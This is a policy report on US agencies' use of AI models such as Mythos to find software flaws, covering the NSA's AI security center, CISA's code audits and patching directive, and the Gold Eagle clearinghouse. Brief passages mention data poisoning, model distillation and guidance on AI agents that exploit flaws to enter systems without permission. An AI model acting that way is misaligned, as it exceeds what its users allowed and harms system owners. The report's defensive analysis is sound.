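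Georgia Tech's project, which GTRI's *Protecting Patients* (2026) calls H-VIPER, will use software that imitates many types of device to help hospital staff find, track and fix flaws. Trail of Bits is building a system that produces and checks several remedies for each flaw. Northeastern University is making digital copies of a hospital's devices so that staff can see what a patch might disrupt before they install it. The contest did not test installation, because its systems' work ended when they submitted a patch.

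## The NSA's AI security center

Few agencies know more about software flaws than the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and helps protect the US government's classified ones. Its AI security center has the narrower job of protecting AI systems from theft and manipulation. Separately, the NSA uses AI to find flaws in other software. According to press accounts, its analysts and security testers have done this with a private company's model, Claude Mythos.

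### Founding and change of name

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced the center on September 28, 2023, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. In *NSA AI Security Center*, the security writer Schneier quotes an account that traces the decision to an NSA study that had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge.

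The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defense contractors, technology companies and other agencies. This placement is sensible because private companies build most advanced AI, but the center's future there is uncertain. In September 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, began replacing the NSA's directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center. In late October, the NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center as part of the Collaboration Center.

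On September 29, 2026, the White House ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). It argued that the new term better captures what the technology can do, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The NSA website still linked to the "Artificial Intelligence Security Center" on October 1, but by October 20 the NSA was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center.

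The center's new name did not change its subject. The order defines "superintelligence" the way existing law defines artificial intelligence, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter would meet this definition. In the AI industry, the term usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

### Protecting AI and searching with AI

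The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the center's field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The work covers training data, models and the whole development process.

Suppose a ministry runs a language model that answers staff questions about its records. Work like the center's would involve checking whether an outsider could plant false text in the training data, get the model to reveal a confidential file, or copy its parameters. A vulnerability discovery program would instead use a model to search the ministry's payroll software for flaws. The two jobs overlap because AI systems run on ordinary software, and a memory error in a server could let an attacker reach the parameters. On its page, the center promises to "detect and counter" vulnerabilities in AI systems but does not mention using AI to find them.

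The guidance that the NSA has published on AI since the center's founding, some of it in the center's name and much of it with CISA and foreign agencies, fits this narrower purpose:

| Date | Guidance | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Building and running AI systems securely |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Running AI systems that another organization built |
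| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Protecting the data that AI systems train and run on |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Adding AI to systems that control physical equipment |
| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Handling AI agents that act outside the user's intent |

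The October 2026 guidance comes closest to addressing vulnerability discovery, but it treats the ability as a hazard. Its ten practices cover how organizations should prepare for incidents while testing models. In one kind of incident, an agent finds and exploits a flaw to enter a system without permission. A government that ran its own flaw-finding model would need such precautions, because it would be giving the model tools and asking it to look for ways in.

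The center also helps test models, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Citing press reports, Horizon says the center works on evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409, so the agency needs a good idea of how well models can hack. OpenAI and other companies have argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. Even after testing a model's ability to find flaws, the government would still have much to do to run it on its own code and get the flaws fixed.

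### What Memorandum 11 asks of the center

President Trump gave the center its most specific public task on June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), he directed the NSA's director to work through the center to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The director, the secretaries of War and Energy, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies.

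The memorandum singles out *distillation* as a threat. An attacker sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model can pick up much of the first one's ability without the attacker having to break into a server or copy the parameters. Patching software does little against this, because the attacker uses the service normally. The company running the model has to recognize suspicious patterns of questions and block the accounts behind them.

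The partnerships may also include joint *red-team exercises*, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The government may help companies vet staff, share intelligence about threats, improve the physical and digital security of data centers, and do security research that companies cannot do alone. The memorandum does not require any of these particular forms of help, and companies can decline to take part. It also does not require the agencies to publish what they have agreed.

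Another possible form of help is technical support like that already available to defense contractors. In October the NSA named three examples of its services for them: attack surface management, which looks for weak points that outsiders can reach; protective DNS, which blocks connections to known malicious addresses; and NSA intelligence on threats. These services can protect a small company that has no access to a frontier model. The NSA's announcement includes no results for them, and it is unclear from these examples whether the agency also tests contractors' networks with automated attacks.

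The memorandum favors adapting commercial or open-source technology for the agencies' own AI, but lets them build or customize systems internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also directs them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon was worried about this possibility in its dispute with Anthropic.

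A contract of this kind protects an agency against its vendor but not against the government's own orders, such as the export directive that cut off Mythos 5 a week later.

### Defending a state AI project

A state that trains its own AI has to protect the parameters, the training data, the data center and the accounts of everyone with access to them. Better vulnerability discovery helps with only part of this. If an employee with legitimate access copies the parameters onto a drive, there may be no software flaw to patch. The state would have to limit who can access the files, vet those people and watch for unusually large transfers.

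Most of the help listed in Memorandum 11 does not depend on a frontier model. A government cut off from American AI services could still vet its staff, guard its buildings, keep its training machines off the internet and use the NSA's free published guidance. Its model would also be at less risk of distillation if only a few officials could query it, because attackers would have far fewer chances than with a public model.

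The missing model would matter more in red-team exercises, because testers with weaker tools than a real attacker may overlook the attacker's route. The state would also have to find flaws in the software that trains and serves its model, the same discovery problem that other government programs face.

Foreign governments can count on the center only for its publications. Nakasone said it would work with "select foreign partners", a group unlikely to include rivals. Under Memorandum 11, US intelligence agencies must also prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness. A state with an ambitious AI project might therefore have to defend it against the NSA.

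### The NSA's use of Mythos

On April 19, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was the first to report that the NSA was using the model. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA had Mythos, and one said it was being used more widely within the Defense Department. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with it. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters covered the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The NSA's British counterparts, however, said they had access through Britain's AI Security Institute.

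At a banking committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited General Rudd as saying that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks.

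An unnamed official confirmed on June 23 that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Together, these accounts make it likely that government testers used the model to find real flaws. The evidence for "almost all" and "in hours" is much weaker, because both phrases come from one senator's secondhand and disputed description.

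The evidence that Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA is even weaker. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a Financial Times report that there were about half a dozen. The same report claimed that the agency used Mythos in offensive operations, but Small Wars Journal cautioned that nobody had confirmed this. If the engineers were there, Anthropic was supplying the NSA with skilled staff as well as a model. A break with the company could then deprive the agency of some of the people who knew best how to use Mythos.

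The June export directive showed that the arrangement was fragile. One of Defense One's two unnamed sources said some NSA analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose Mythos 5. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who corrected Warner said the red teams had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program. The NSA therefore depended on a private company's program for at least some tests of its classified networks.

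It is uncertain how much capability the red teams lost. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This request gave them a reason to play down Mythos's advantages, but many said they had experience with the alternatives because they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

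The NSA regained access after the administration lifted the restrictions. By August the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to a New York Times report summarized in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Current and former officials said it was testing the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is the most detailed public account of the work, though it relies on unnamed officials.

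Defense One also reported that the NSA had obtained exceptions to the Pentagon's ban for its work with Anthropic. One possible legal route is a waiver under Memorandum 11. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, including for tests and threat intelligence. The NSA has not publicly explained which route it used.

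Outsiders cannot judge how well the NSA's use of Mythos worked because the details are secret. It would help to know how many flaws were found, and whether the testers began outside the networks or already had a password and the source code. "In hours" would mean something quite different in each case. Outsiders also don't know whether an older model would have found the same flaws, or how many the agencies have repaired.

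They also cannot tell what the NSA does when it finds a flaw in a commercial product that both the United States and its adversaries use. The NSA could report the flaw to the supplier, which would protect everyone who uses the product, or keep it for spying. An agency that only defends networks has no such conflict. The conflict makes the NSA an uncertain source of fixes for other governments, even if its testers are very good at finding flaws.

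### Commercial models on the most classified networks

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" on the commercial market, but he did not name the models it already used. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government environment, or getting a model for security tests of classified networks. An air-gapped network would require a local copy.

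By June, General Rudd had set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force to work out how to run leading commercial models safely on their most classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a Politico report in which three people familiar with the effort said Rudd had announced the task force in an internal email. According to Horizon, the AI security center supplies technical expertise. This is probably the center's most direct contribution to AI-driven defense, because a model must be protected from manipulation before it can be allowed to work on secret systems.

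The Pentagon had already agreed in May with several large technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, although it had been the first AI company to deploy models there, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department said that using several suppliers would prevent dependence on one. How it would use the models was unclear, so the agreements are not evidence that any of them has replaced Mythos in vulnerability discovery.

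Cyber Command received dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026 and is using it to try commercial products and build infrastructure that lets operators switch between them, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Novotny, an official, told Axios that operators will be able to switch even to models developed outside the United States.

Memorandum 11 gave officials until September 3 to plan enough computing power for the national security agencies, including high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money. It also called for exchanges, by October 3, through which agencies could share models and data across separate networks. Several agencies could then use a tested model without each having to approve and install it on its own.

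In all these plans the government supplies the networks, the computing facilities, the security tests and the software for switching models, while companies supply most of the models. The NSA would be better protected against losing any one vendor than it was in June under its arrangement for Mythos. A smaller state could copy the switching software fairly cheaply, but it would have less power to persuade several American companies to provide their best models.

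## CISA's AI tools and its search of federal code

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2018, helps protect federal civilian agencies' systems and critical infrastructure such as the power grid and water utilities. It had no access to Mythos while the NSA was testing the model on classified networks. CISA got access in June 2026, almost two months after the first reports that the NSA was using Mythos.

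### What CISA can order and see

CISA's strongest power is the *binding operational directive*, an instruction that civilian agencies must follow. These directives do not apply to national security systems or certain systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued in June. CISA can only advise companies, states and cities.

CISA also scans agencies' internet-facing systems from outside. According to ExecutiveGov, its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program provides tools and dashboards that help agencies see what they are running inside their networks. GAO found that CISA had not finished the program's work on detecting threats on individual computers and tracking equipment in the cloud. Such gaps limit what any AI tool can achieve, because agencies cannot patch servers they do not know they have.

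### The pilot of 2023 and 2024

CISA first tested AI for vulnerability detection more than two years before Mythos Preview. Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Homeland Security to run a pilot on critical government software, systems and networks. The work also fitted the agency's AI roadmap for 2023 and 2024, whose goals were to use AI for defense, protect AI systems and deter attackers from using AI. CISA (2025) has since archived the roadmap.

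From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA ran a pilot comparing security products that used AI, including language models, with products that did not. It limited the pilot to products available by the end of 2023 and to a service it already offered, and it required a clear, testable definition of accuracy. Staff tried the products during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. The White House was due to receive a report on the pilot on July 26, 2024.

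CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, a fact sheet on the project, concludes that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new product that improved detection very little, and some products behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to diagnose.

The fact sheet does not name the products or give their detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far short they fell. Its conclusion about the tools' abilities is surely out of date, but the one about analysts' time may still hold, since the British teams relied on human experts for their best findings even in 2026.

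GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the department's published inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity was also inaccurate.

### Waiting for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic told Axios it had briefed CISA on what Mythos Preview could do. Two unnamed sources said CISA did not have the model, although the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it.

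The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not explain the delay, because Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the company could still do business with the rest of the government in mid-April. CISA may have been waiting for the White House, since National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil inside CISA had also slowed the agency down.

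On June 2, Executive Order 14409 made CISA responsible for helping other organizations get access to powerful models, about a week before CISA itself had full access to Mythos Preview. Kelley (2026) reported on June 11, in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan agencies' networks. A few days later, a US official and a second person confirmed that CISA had received the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

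CISA still lacked clear instructions from Cairncross's office on how to use the model. Technology leaders at other agencies had also complained privately that the office had not briefed them properly on using the model to look for flaws. The instructions would need to settle questions such as which code an agency may send to a vendor and who has to fix the flaws the model finds.

The June 12 export directive came within days of CISA getting access to Mythos Preview. The directive did not cover that older version, so the agency apparently kept its model when some NSA analysts lost theirs. This was probably luck, and if CISA had received the newest version, its search might have stopped almost as soon as it began.

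### The search of federal code

By July 6, CISA was using Mythos to search government code repositories for flaws that spies and criminals could exploit. Three people familiar with the work described it to Reuters, whose story Insurance Journal published as *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). One of them said the Attack Surface Evaluation team was doing the scanning. This team already carried out security assessments and hacking exercises across the government.

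Two of the sources said the audits had found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not determine how much code the team had searched, what kinds of flaws it had found or how serious they were. CISA and Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions about the project.

The "large number" the sources described could include known or unconfirmed flaws, as with the British pilot's findings and Anthropic's candidates. If they meant everything the model had flagged, the number of serious, new flaws in federal code could be far smaller. The sources also did not say how many flaws the agencies had repaired, which matters most for the agencies' security.

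CISA has good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret, since they would help attackers. It could still publish totals and repair times, much as the British government published the number and cost of its findings.

The officials in Kelley's report had discussed scanning networks, while Reuters' sources described a search of code. A network scan mostly finds machines that are exposed, badly configured or missing a patch. A code search can find flaws nobody has reported, but it leaves out commercial products whose source code the suppliers hold.

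### The directive on patching

On June 10, at about the time it gained access to Mythos Preview, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive on which flaws civilian agencies should patch first. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

Agencies have to answer four questions about each flaw:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
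2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does the attack give partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard identifier for published vulnerabilities. The agency concerned has to answer only the first, which CISA cannot answer because it cannot know where each copy of the software runs.

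If Heartbleed appeared today on an agency's public website and attackers were already using it, it would have three of the four attributes: outsiders could reach the site, the flaw would be on CISA's list, and a short script could send the false message. CISA would probably classify the attacker's control as partial, because the flaw only lets an attacker read memory. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said flaws with at least three attributes need a patch within three days, which would include Heartbleed. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions the three-day deadline only for flaws with all four, which would exclude it.

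These are calendar days, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. Agencies have longer to fix less urgent flaws and can leave the least urgent until the system's next major upgrade. Taking an exposed system off the internet can change its deadline.

For some of the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the sequence that CISA recommends, counted from the moment it adds a flaw to its list:

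| Time after listing | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Work out whether the flaw requires this check and call in the response team |
| 2 to 24 hours | Save evidence, including the contents of memory, then install the patch |
| 6 to 24 hours | Begin isolating the affected systems |
| 24 to 48 hours | Look for signs of an intruder or stolen data |
| 48 to 72 hours | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

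Collecting evidence comes before patching because restarting a computer to install a patch can erase traces of an attack from the computer's memory. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who has already created another way in.

Agencies had 60 days (until August 9, 2026) to update their procedures and 180 days (until December 7) to adopt the new deadlines. They must also keep their systems open to CISA's scans and confirm their internet addresses and domain names every quarter. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory by the same December date. The directive doesn't bind other contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts for any necessary changes.

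CISA was already setting short deadlines before December. On Tuesday, October 27, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order about flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on.

Wiley Rein's lawyers called the directive's timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Butera disagreed and said CISA had chosen three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could manage it. By CISA's count, only 1 percent of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. The rule looks workable on those figures, though an agency with many public websites would have more urgent flaws, and patching even 1 percent could be a lot of work for an agency with a very long list of vulnerabilities.

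The directive speeds up the installation of existing patches, so it helps much less with the flaws Mythos finds. It sets priorities using CVE numbers and CISA's list of exploited flaws, and a new flaw in software that only one agency uses would normally have no CVE number and not be on the list. Wiley Rein's lawyers also note that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. A flaw that Mythos finds in an agency's own code has no patch until the agency's programmers write one, so the code search adds to the patches they have to write.

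### Plans for sorting flaws with AI

Before CISA had Mythos, it was interested in using AI for the more clerical job of tracking published flaws. CyberScoop's *AI can help track an ever-growing body of vulnerabilities, CISA official says* (2025) reports that a CISA official said at a September 2025 event that AI could help organizations keep up with the growing catalog. The June directive made this job more important, because agencies now rely on CISA's answers to three questions about every CVE number. If AI helps people find more flaws, CISA has to answer those questions more often.

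Language models may suit this work because the answers often depend on written descriptions and sample attack code. But a model could wrongly classify an attack as impossible to automate, and every agency relying on that answer might then patch too late. People would still need to check at least the most consequential answers.

CISA has also been trying to improve the data. In September 2026 it published a plan for the CVE program, which *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) describes as part of an effort to begin a "Quality Era". Outside experts were skeptical and objected that the plan didn't deal with software identifiers, the standard names that let a computer match a published flaw to an installed product. CISA also hadn't released its baseline measurements, and without them outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the data improves.

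In October, Butera discussed CISA's part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and plans for AI-driven vulnerability management in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026). Four days earlier, Geller (2026) had reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the administration's latest AI security project. CISA can run its own tools without being on every task force, but in the spring it had apparently depended on the White House for access to Mythos.

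### Fewer people for more work

CISA has taken on this work with far fewer staff, having lost roughly a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more people, another quarter of the staff. At the same time, acting director Nick Andersen told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for critical jobs.

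Those figures imply that about 3,000 employees remained and about 1,500 had left. Three hundred new employees would replace about one in five of those who left, and they would need time to learn what their predecessors knew.

The agency has also lost people in the jobs most relevant to AI and software flaws. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and by May 2026 nobody had replaced her. Sandy Radesky, the associate director for vulnerability management, announced her departure after nearly three years, as MeriTalk's *Senior CISA Executive Sandy Radesky Announces Departure* reported. Shelly Hartsook, who oversaw the program that provides agencies with monitoring tools, also left. Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of vulnerability response, departed in October 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

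The cuts may not explain all of CISA's weaknesses, since some experts told Axios they had doubted its effectiveness at protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts. An industry source said that many of the remaining employees were experienced, but companies no longer knew whom to share intelligence with. CISA needs those relationships when a flaw is in a company's product, and a better AI model cannot restore them.

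In an advisory dated November 30, 2026, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used *agentic offensive frameworks*, tools in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

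According to CISA, these tools let attackers work faster and attack more targets, but don't change their methods. The FBI warned that one of the tools, Artex, lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. Canadian officials have dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. Even a three-day patching deadline looks slow by comparison, though the attackers in those cases may have used stolen passwords or old flaws.

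Several federal departments, including the Treasury, Justice and Agriculture, disclosed breaches that autumn, but Greig does not attribute all of them to AI tools. Breaches need investigators, and CISA has also offered to help agencies with the checks its directive requires. People with the skills for this work could otherwise be confirming the flaws that Mythos finds. A shortage of them matters more as the model gets better at finding flaws.

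### GAO's case for a fallback

For its November 2026 assessment of AI in cybersecurity, GAO reviewed the literature, interviewed people in agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. It found that AI helps defenders analyze network traffic, sort through large amounts of data quickly and find flaws in source code. It also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defense, so CISA cannot look up whether Mythos or a cheaper model would suit its work better.

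A model that finds software flaws can do little about some attacks. In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used stolen credentials and several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. A search of the devices' source code might have found nothing wrong, but a second login step would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

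GAO lists 16 options for policymakers without endorsing any particular combination. One is to keep rule-based tools or manual procedures as a fallback for critical security work in case an AI system fails or becomes unavailable. The June cutoff of Mythos 5 shows why a fallback is useful. Others include checking an AI tool's output before and during use, and requiring a person to approve consequential actions.

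Another option is to keep workers' existing security skills in practice, because a fallback works only if somebody can still operate it. This takes time and money even when the AI works well. An agency that used Mythos to justify more staff cuts would save money at first, but after a cutoff it could have neither the model nor the people to do the work without it.

### What CISA could have done without Mythos

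CISA supplied the testers and its authority over civilian agencies, the government supplied the code, and Anthropic supplied the model. The public accounts do not describe the harness or identify whose computers the model ran on, so it is unclear whether CISA could have switched to another model quickly.

Most of CISA's defensive work would have continued without Mythos. CISA could still have scanned exposed systems, listed the flaws that attackers were using and ordered federal agencies to patch them. That would have dealt with much of the danger, because attackers frequently use known flaws. Another country could copy these measures without a frontier model, though it would need the legal power to make its agencies comply.

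CISA could also have searched federal code with a different commercial model and a good harness, much as the British teams did. The open-source systems from DARPA's contest would have been harder to use on code without fuzz targets. If CISA did start with another model that spring, waiting for Mythos may have done it little harm.

The loss would have been any serious flaws that only Mythos could find, and nobody has published a count of those. CISA could estimate it by running Mythos and a weaker model on the same repositories, with the same harness and budget, and having its testers confirm the results without knowing which model produced them. If the weaker model missed many serious flaws, CISA would have a strong reason to protect access to Mythos, but if it missed few, the agency would do better to spend the money on people to fix flaws. CISA ran a broadly similar comparison in 2023 to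 test whether AI helped at all.

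## Gold Eagle: coordinating repairs across government and industry

Agencies don't own much of the software they run, and CISA cannot order the companies or volunteers who maintain it to fix it. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs when AI finds flaws.

### Too many reports, and the same flaw twice

By October 2026, some open-source maintainers had stopped accepting AI-written bug reports. Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, said that a maintainer will not respond to hundreds of AI-written reports (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*). He thought most of the reports probably described real bugs. The maintainer still has to work out whether each bug matters and whether the proposed fix is good.

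Several people may also find the same flaw, especially if they run similar models over the same popular software. This happened in PHP, where two flaws allowed attackers to run their own code on web servers. OpenAI's post about the repair, *Patch the Planet*, says that the security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model and that another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. OpenAI, the maintainers and several security companies spent about two months preparing fixes and other protections. But *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP released its patches.

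### Who runs Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle's legal basis is Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The order called for a voluntary partnership with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The partnership's tasks are to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which to repair first, and distribute patches. It launched 12 days after the order's 30-day deadline.

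The White House (2026) said the system would use the government's existing authorities and resources. Gold Eagle therefore has no new power to make a company report a flaw or fix one. Published accounts give the participants these roles:

| Participant | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Houses and manages the clearinghouse |
| CISA | Helps run it and discloses flaws through an existing platform |
| Department of War | Contributes, in ways that officials have not spelled out |
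| Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University | Runs the reporting platform and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts handle disclosure |
| AI companies | Supply models that search for flaws |
| Open-source projects and infrastructure companies | Help to design the system, and repair or update their software |

These accounts do not fully agree on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* names the Treasury as manager. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, still described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

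The administration did not name its private partners at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would take part. A senior White House official told reporters that closed models, including Mythos, would search for vulnerabilities. Two weeks earlier, the government had lifted the restrictions that took Mythos 5 offline.

Reports enter through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform that CERT/CC developed and uses to coordinate disclosure. CISA describes Gold Eagle as an addition to its existing VINCE platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. CyberScoop's account of the launch, however, calls the platform new. The government seems to have built software, with the institute's help, that lets VINCE handle far more reports. The platform and its analysts come from a university, and companies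 provide the models and some of the engineers.

### One report, from submission to notice

Suppose a bank plans to run a commercial model over an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. If the bank takes part in Gold Eagle, it should first learn whether another participant is already searching that library. The bank runs the model, which reports that the library copies data without checking its length. Its engineers write an input that crashes the library and submit it through VINCE, which Cybersecurity Dive says anyone can use.

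The software then has to confirm the flaw and remove duplicate reports. Officials have not explained in detail how it does this. For a memory error like this one, it could rerun the proof and compare the crash with those in earlier reports. Duplicates are harder to find when two reports describe the same mistake in access rules in different words and neither includes a crash.

Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would then use automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports before CERT/CC considered them for coordinated disclosure. In that process, the finder, the maintainers and the affected suppliers keep a flaw private while they prepare a fix. A minor bug might never reach coordinated disclosure, but the bank's report probably would because a flaw in a widely used library can affect many products.

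A White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that a team of government and industry engineers is supposed to help sort, rank and fix flaws. Either these engineers or the library's maintainers would write and test a patch for the bank's flaw, and the maintainers would decide whether to accept it. Some suppliers need time to put the patched library into their own products, but telling them early increases the risk of a leak. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to share flaws with those affected without revealing the flaws to attackers.

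Finally, a public notice tells everyone to update. A hospital whose medical records system uses the library may have to wait for the system's supplier to provide the update, then find a safe time to restart the machines. Gold Eagle can tell the hospital that the update is urgent but cannot require anyone to install it.

### No published results by December

Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports by the day of its launch, according to the White House. By early December 2026, however, the agencies do not appear to have published how many reports they had received, how many flaws they had helped to patch, or how long the repairs took. Five sets of figures would allow a judgment:

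| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reports received, confirmed and set aside as duplicates | How much sorting Gold Eagle spares the maintainers |
| Time from report to released patch, by severity | Whether dangerous flaws get fixed quickly |
| Patches offered, accepted and later corrected | Whether the engineers' help is useful |
| Share of affected systems updated after a week and a month | Whether the repairs reach users |
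| The same measures for similar flaws reported elsewhere | Whether Gold Eagle makes a difference |

The comparison in the last row matters because Gold Eagle may choose the most urgent flaws, which maintainers would have fixed quickly anyway. In July, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, asked the government to record repair rates, time to patch and bug recurrence from before the program started. She wrote in the firm's *Gold Eagle* that without this baseline, nobody will know whether the program helped.

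### Doubts about scale, leadership and staff

At the launch, officials promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month later expected much less. Moussouris pointed out that Gold Eagle can keep its own participants from scanning the same code, but researchers outside it will still scan whatever they choose. She thought it more realistic for the government to coordinate its own agencies' scans. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, did not expect people to report flaws to Gold Eagle first, but thought it could be useful when a flaw needs national coordination.

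Several private programs had already started similar work. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organizes findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, which sells AI tools for securing code, saw no need for government involvement. Stamos and Lorenc both have products or programs to promote. CISA has said that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts instead of replacing them. That makes the program seem more useful, but it also makes the promises made at its launch seem inflated.

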